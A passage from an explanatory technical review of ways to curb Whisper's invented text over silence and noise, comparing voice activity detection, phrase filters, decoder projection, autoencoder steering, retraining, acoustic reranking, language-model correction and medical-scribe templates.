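| Keep one candidate transcript while decoding | 21.3% | 107.2% |
| Skip silences longer than 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero VAD | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Delete loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero VAD, then delete loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

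The choice of voice activity detector (VAD) matters. Changing the decoding settings helped much less. Limiting decoding to one candidate changed almost nothing because Whisper already did that by default. Software that removes background noise didn't help either.

The two zeros were guaranteed because the researchers counted only loops and phrases on their list as "detected insertions", and the filter deletes exactly those. Word error rate is more informative here. It was still 17.1% with the filter alone and 6.5% with the best combination, although Whisper had made no mistakes on the original recordings. Some of the remaining errors may be unlisted insertions, and others may be real words that the VAD cut off.

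A VAD can fail in both directions. Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classified only 61% of the environmental sounds in ESC-50, so it may let a lot of pure noise through. A stricter setting would stop more noise but also remove quiet speech. Mishra, Bolla and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, describe a captioning system that tries to avoid both errors. Warner Bros. Discovery has used it for television programmes since August 2026. It works as follows:

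1. A strict VAD accepts the clear speech.
2. The stretches it rejects go through up to three more passes, each with looser settings.
3. If every pass rejects a stretch, Gemini 2.5 Pro must judge that it contains an intelligible word, and a second VAD must find at least a quarter of a second of speech.
4. From a stretch that passes these checks, Whisper receives only the longest burst of speech.

On 100 programmes, the system missed 19.1 words per 1,000, compared with 28.8 for WhisperX, a common way of combining Whisper with a VAD. It added 17.4 words per 1,000, compared with 19.1 for WhisperX. The system therefore recovered faint speech without adding more words, though the count of added words includes ordinary mistakes. The VAD may not account for all of the improvement, because the system also separates voices from music and transcribes a segment again if it contains a loop. Loops were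 rare, with 55 in 9,001 segments.

Voice activity detection (VAD) cannot remove the padding that Whisper adds to short clips, so even perfect VAD might not have prevented the insertion of the peanut-butter recipe.

### Deleting known phrases

Barański and colleagues built a filter that removes phrases Whisper had produced more than four times from non-speech audio, but only if they are rare in ordinary English. It removes "Thanks for watching" but not Whisper's most frequent insertion, "Thank you", which is too common in ordinary English.

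Adding "thank you" to the list would remove those insertions, but it would also delete the phrase when a patient says it to the doctor. Because the text is the same in both cases, Barański and colleagues also check whether the sounds of a listed phrase fit the audio, though their results don't show how many real phrases this saves. They suggest adapting the list to the setting. For example, a subtitle credit is safe to delete from a doctor's dictation.

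Zolkepli compiled a much longer list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real recordings without voices, 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. On clips from the same collection that contained speech, around a fifth of the outputs also matched, and some of those may have been correct. He concludes that such a list works only once something else has established that the clip contains no speech.

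### Editing the decoder's internal state

Filters and VADs don't change the model, and some of Whisper's own safeguards depend on the software that runs it. For example, Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models in production, has no setting for the no-speech threshold. This is one reason to change what happens inside the model.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala do this without any retraining. At each step, a layer of the decoder represents its current state as a list of numbers, h. The researchers collected these lists for non-speech clips that made Whisper write text and for clips that it correctly left blank. They paired the two groups, subtracted one list from the other, and used a standard technique called singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the difference. During transcription, they remove the part of the state that lies along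 those directions:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Each row of B is one direction, hBᵀ measures how far the state h extends along each direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4) and B is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4) when α is 1 and (1.5, 4) when α is 0.5. For Whisper large-v3, four directions were removed completely (α = 1) in layer 28 of 32.

Applying the projection to every clip also disturbs the transcription of real speech, so the method uses it selectively. Whisper first transcribes the clip normally. If its no-speech probability is below 0.05, the method keeps that transcript. Otherwise, Whisper transcribes the clip again with the projection and discards the text if the new no-speech probability exceeds 0.6. The projection raises this probability for clips without speech, so it works largely by making Whisper's existing filter reject more of them.

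Averaged over three model sizes and three sound collections, the share of non-speech clips for which the models produced text fell from 31.31% to 3.74% with the gate and 2.44% without it. The next table compares the method with simpler ones for large-v3 alone, and its last two columns are for clear audiobook recordings.

| Method | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate | Spoken clips rejected as empty |
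|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Whisper | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Phrase filter | 44.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| No-speech threshold of 0.5 | 46.0% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
| VAD (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Projection on every clip | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

The VAD did almost as well as gated projection and rejected no speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala count it as a drawback that a VAD is an extra program, but losing one spoken clip in 35 seems a higher price. (The word error rates are less comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured 2.12% for unmodified Whisper on the same audiobooks. Differences in software evidently matter.)

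Lowering Whisper medium's no-speech threshold from the usual 0.6 to 0.4 gave about two thirds of the reduction that projection achieved at 0.6. The lower threshold rejected only 0.8% of spoken clips, while projection rejected 7.0%.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest sending rejected clips to a person instead of deleting them. That would matter most for hesitant or quiet speakers, whose speech probably resembles silence more than audiobook speech does. Rejecting clips would also be a crude remedy when an invented sentence follows real speech, because it would delete both.

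Aparin and colleagues instead changed the encoder's internal states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each state as a combination of a few features from a large set. For large-v3, the set has 10,240 features, of which 50 are active at a time. A classifier identified the features that best predicted when the model would output text for non-speech audio. The researchers then shifted the top ten features in the direction associated with silence, each by five times its average strength, and converted the result back into an encoder state.

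Applying this to the last encoder layer reduced the share of non-speech clips for which the model produced text from 86.88% to 29.03%, while word error rate on clear audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 2.38%. Changing two layers reduced the share slightly further, to 27.33%, but raised the word error rate to 3.70%. For Whisper small, the share fell from 72.63% to 14.11%. Shifting the encoder state directly, without the autoencoder, barely helped large-v3, which still produced text for 82.37% of the clips.

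Accuracy fell much more in Chinese than in English. On one Chinese test, the last-layer change raised the share of wrong characters from 9.29% to 42.87%. Passing the encoder's states through the autoencoder caused some of this damage even with no shift, probably because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech.

### Training a model to write nothing

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang and colleagues retrained only the three groups of attention heads that they had linked to producing text from noise, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the share of city-sound clips that produced any text fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, and the number of outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. Word error rate on clear audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

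When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder on the same material, it wrote almost nothing over noise (0.01%), but its word error rate on speech was 100%. Restricting the training to part of the decoder was therefore essential. Wang and colleagues did not retrain three other heads for comparison, so it is less clear that these particular heads were essential.

Training on empty clips may also teach a model to write less in general. To test this, Zolkepli used text-to-speech programs to make recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. He trained Whisper large-v3 twice in each of 33 different ways, once with 22,845 of these recordings and once without them. The rest of the training material, including thousands of empty clips, was the same both times.

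The usable models trained without the spoken phrases produced somewhat less text over voice-free recordings, but they recovered only 51% to 60% of the phrases actually spoken, compared with 69.8% before training. Adding the phrases to the training data reduced text over voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved recovery in 32, even though it lowered the share of empty clips from 77% to 47%.

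The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. There were only 42 silent clips, so 2.4% is one clip. The model still wrote words for 47.8% of 4,421 real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%. Its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. The test phrases were spoken by synthetic voices like those in the training material, so the gain may be smaller with real speakers.

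Zolkepli also criticises the common practice of training new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out likely hallucinations. He argues that the filtering removes examples from which a model could learn to stay silent. The argument is plausible, but he did not test it by training such a recogniser with and without the filter. Wang and colleagues cite some contrary evidence. Distil-Whisper, which was trained on filtered Whisper transcripts, is reportedly less prone to hallucination than Whisper on long recordings.

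The researchers used only audio without speech to measure how much projection, autoencoder steering and both kinds of retraining reduced insertions. They used audio with speech to check whether these changes did harm. None of these tests shows whether the changes would have kept the model from inserting the peanut-butter recipe.

### Choosing words by their sound

Yan and colleagues' redesigned model gave the text-writing part better access to the audio, but it needed new training. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* tries to give sound more influence in existing speech language models. At each step, the method keeps every token that satisfies

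log P(token) ≥ log P(most probable token) − δ

and then picks the one that best matches the audio. To score the match, it averages the audio features, weighted by the attention that the model's last four layers pay to them, and passes the result through the model's own output layer. With δ at 0.6, a token must be at least 55% as probable as the favourite. If the favourite has 50%, only tokens with at least 27.4% qualify.

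The limit is essential, because when the researchers used the acoustic score to choose from the whole vocabulary, word error rate on normal speech rose by more than 600 percentage points. With the limit, the error rate changed by at most about 0.1 percentage points in the four models they tested.

Reranking was tested on 8,800 outputs in which a model had translated the speech, obeyed a spoken or written instruction, or otherwise gone badly wrong. After reranking, an automatic detector no longer flagged 3,997 of them (45%). Only 1,152 of those, or about 13% of all 8,800, were now close to what the speaker said. Another 2,080 had only ordinary recognition errors, and most of the rest still contained a serious failure.

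This method was tested on speech, but not on text that continues into silence. In the invented example from the theory section, "In" had a 50% probability and the token that ends the transcript had 45%, so both would qualify. It is unclear whether the acoustic score would favour stopping, since silence contains no word to match.

Contrastive decoding gives the model the real input and a deliberately worsened version, and favours tokens that are more probable with the real one. A phrase that is just as probable without the recording gets no advantage. Whisper-CD, a system for long recordings, uses noise, silence and time-shifted audio as the worsened versions. Contrastive decoding works on a similar principle to Sailor and colleagues' measure of how much a word depends on its own sound, and carries a similar risk. Many correct words depend only weakly on their sound, so a strong penalty could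 remove them too.

The researchers who tested reranking also tested a method related to this one that contrasts the model's final layer with an earlier layer instead of using worsened audio. On 800 failures of Qwen3-ASR, it cleared 46.0% according to the detector, compared with 53.1% for reranking. This result is only weak evidence of how well contrasting real and worsened audio would work.

### Correcting the transcript afterwards

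A developer can also ask a large language model to correct a finished transcript. The model doesn't receive the recording, so it can only estimate which words are likely. It may correct a misheard word, but it may also replace an unusual phrase that the speaker actually used, or continue the text past the end of the transcript.

*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a transcript that ended with a character listening to talk about himself, "which heron checked from time to time by saying". The model added a quotation for him. Another transcript contained a question about where a hotel was, and the model replied that it couldn't answer.

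Their method has three stages. The model first checks whether the sentence contains an error and, if it finds none, leaves the sentence unchanged. Otherwise, it locates the suspicious word, works out its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding words and chooses one, repeating this until it is confident in the result. Finally, it checks that it completed every step in the required format. If it did not, the method keeps the original sentence.

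The table shows what happened as they added each part, using DeepSeek-V2 to correct Mandarin transcripts.

| Correction method | Character error rate | Inserted characters per 100 spoken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.06% | 0.12 |
| Plain request to correct the text | 53.10% | 38.76 |
| Check for errors first | 8.19% | 2.10 |
| Add the pronunciation steps | 7.05% | 0.68 |
| Add repeated attempts | 4.89% | 0.27 |
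| Add the final check | 4.69% | 0.20 |

The full method reduced total errors but still left more insertions than there were without correction. With GPT-4o on English audiobooks, insertions also rose slightly while total errors fell. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably follow the plain request much better.

This kind of correction can repair misheard words, but even with a better language model it cannot detect a fluent sentence that nobody said. The first stage looks for sentences that seem wrong, and "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" seems fine. The final check covers the model's own reasoning steps, not the recording.

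### Preventing insertions in summaries

There is less evidence on summaries, and much of it is indirect. Changing the template is an obvious measure, since headings seem to prompt insertions. Fox and colleagues audited two formats of one scribe, but neither format was meant to reduce insertions. A better test would compare an ordinary template with one that allows "not discussed" under every heading.

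A writing procedure that sounds more careful can increase hallucinations. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts first, it produced about 2.2 hallucinated sentences per note, compared with an average of 0.3 in their other experiments.

Giving a scribe the patient's record should prevent some invented names and sexes, but Fox and colleagues gave no scribe a record, so their audit doesn't measure the effect. They also ask what a scribe would do if the record and the conversation disagreed. Switching products may not help much. They cite an NHS evaluation of four scribes in which accuracy varied with the clinical workflow, not the product.

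Fox and colleagues found that scribes filled unknown fields with invented details, which suggests requiring scribes to leave those fields blank. The nearest measured result comes from factual questions. When a model answered each question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed, it made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. A scribe could draft each note twice and leave a field blank where the drafts differ. This might catch a name like "Gemzar", but probably not "no known allergies", because a typical entry is likely to appear in both drafts.

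Research on human memory suggests warnings as another measure, though they were only partly effective in people. When Fang and colleagues simply told the model to output only the corrected text, it still added words. Asking it first whether anything was wrong worked far better.

The psychological idea of source monitoring suggests teaching a system to distinguish what it heard from what it expected. Of the methods tested, Zolkepli's training comes closest to this, although he did not base it on psychology. His training material includes the same phrase both as something a voice said and as something Whisper tends to write when no one said it, so the model has to learn the difference from the sound.

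A medical note could similarly mark each statement as the patient's account, the doctor's observation, an entry from the record or an inference. The rash in the telephone consultation would then have to appear as the patient's description. But if the scribe assigns the labels, it could label the rash "observed" for the same reason that it invented the examination. A link from each statement to the moment in the recording would be more useful, because the doctor could check the statement by listening. A link to the transcript alone would not be enough, since the recogniser may have invented the words there.
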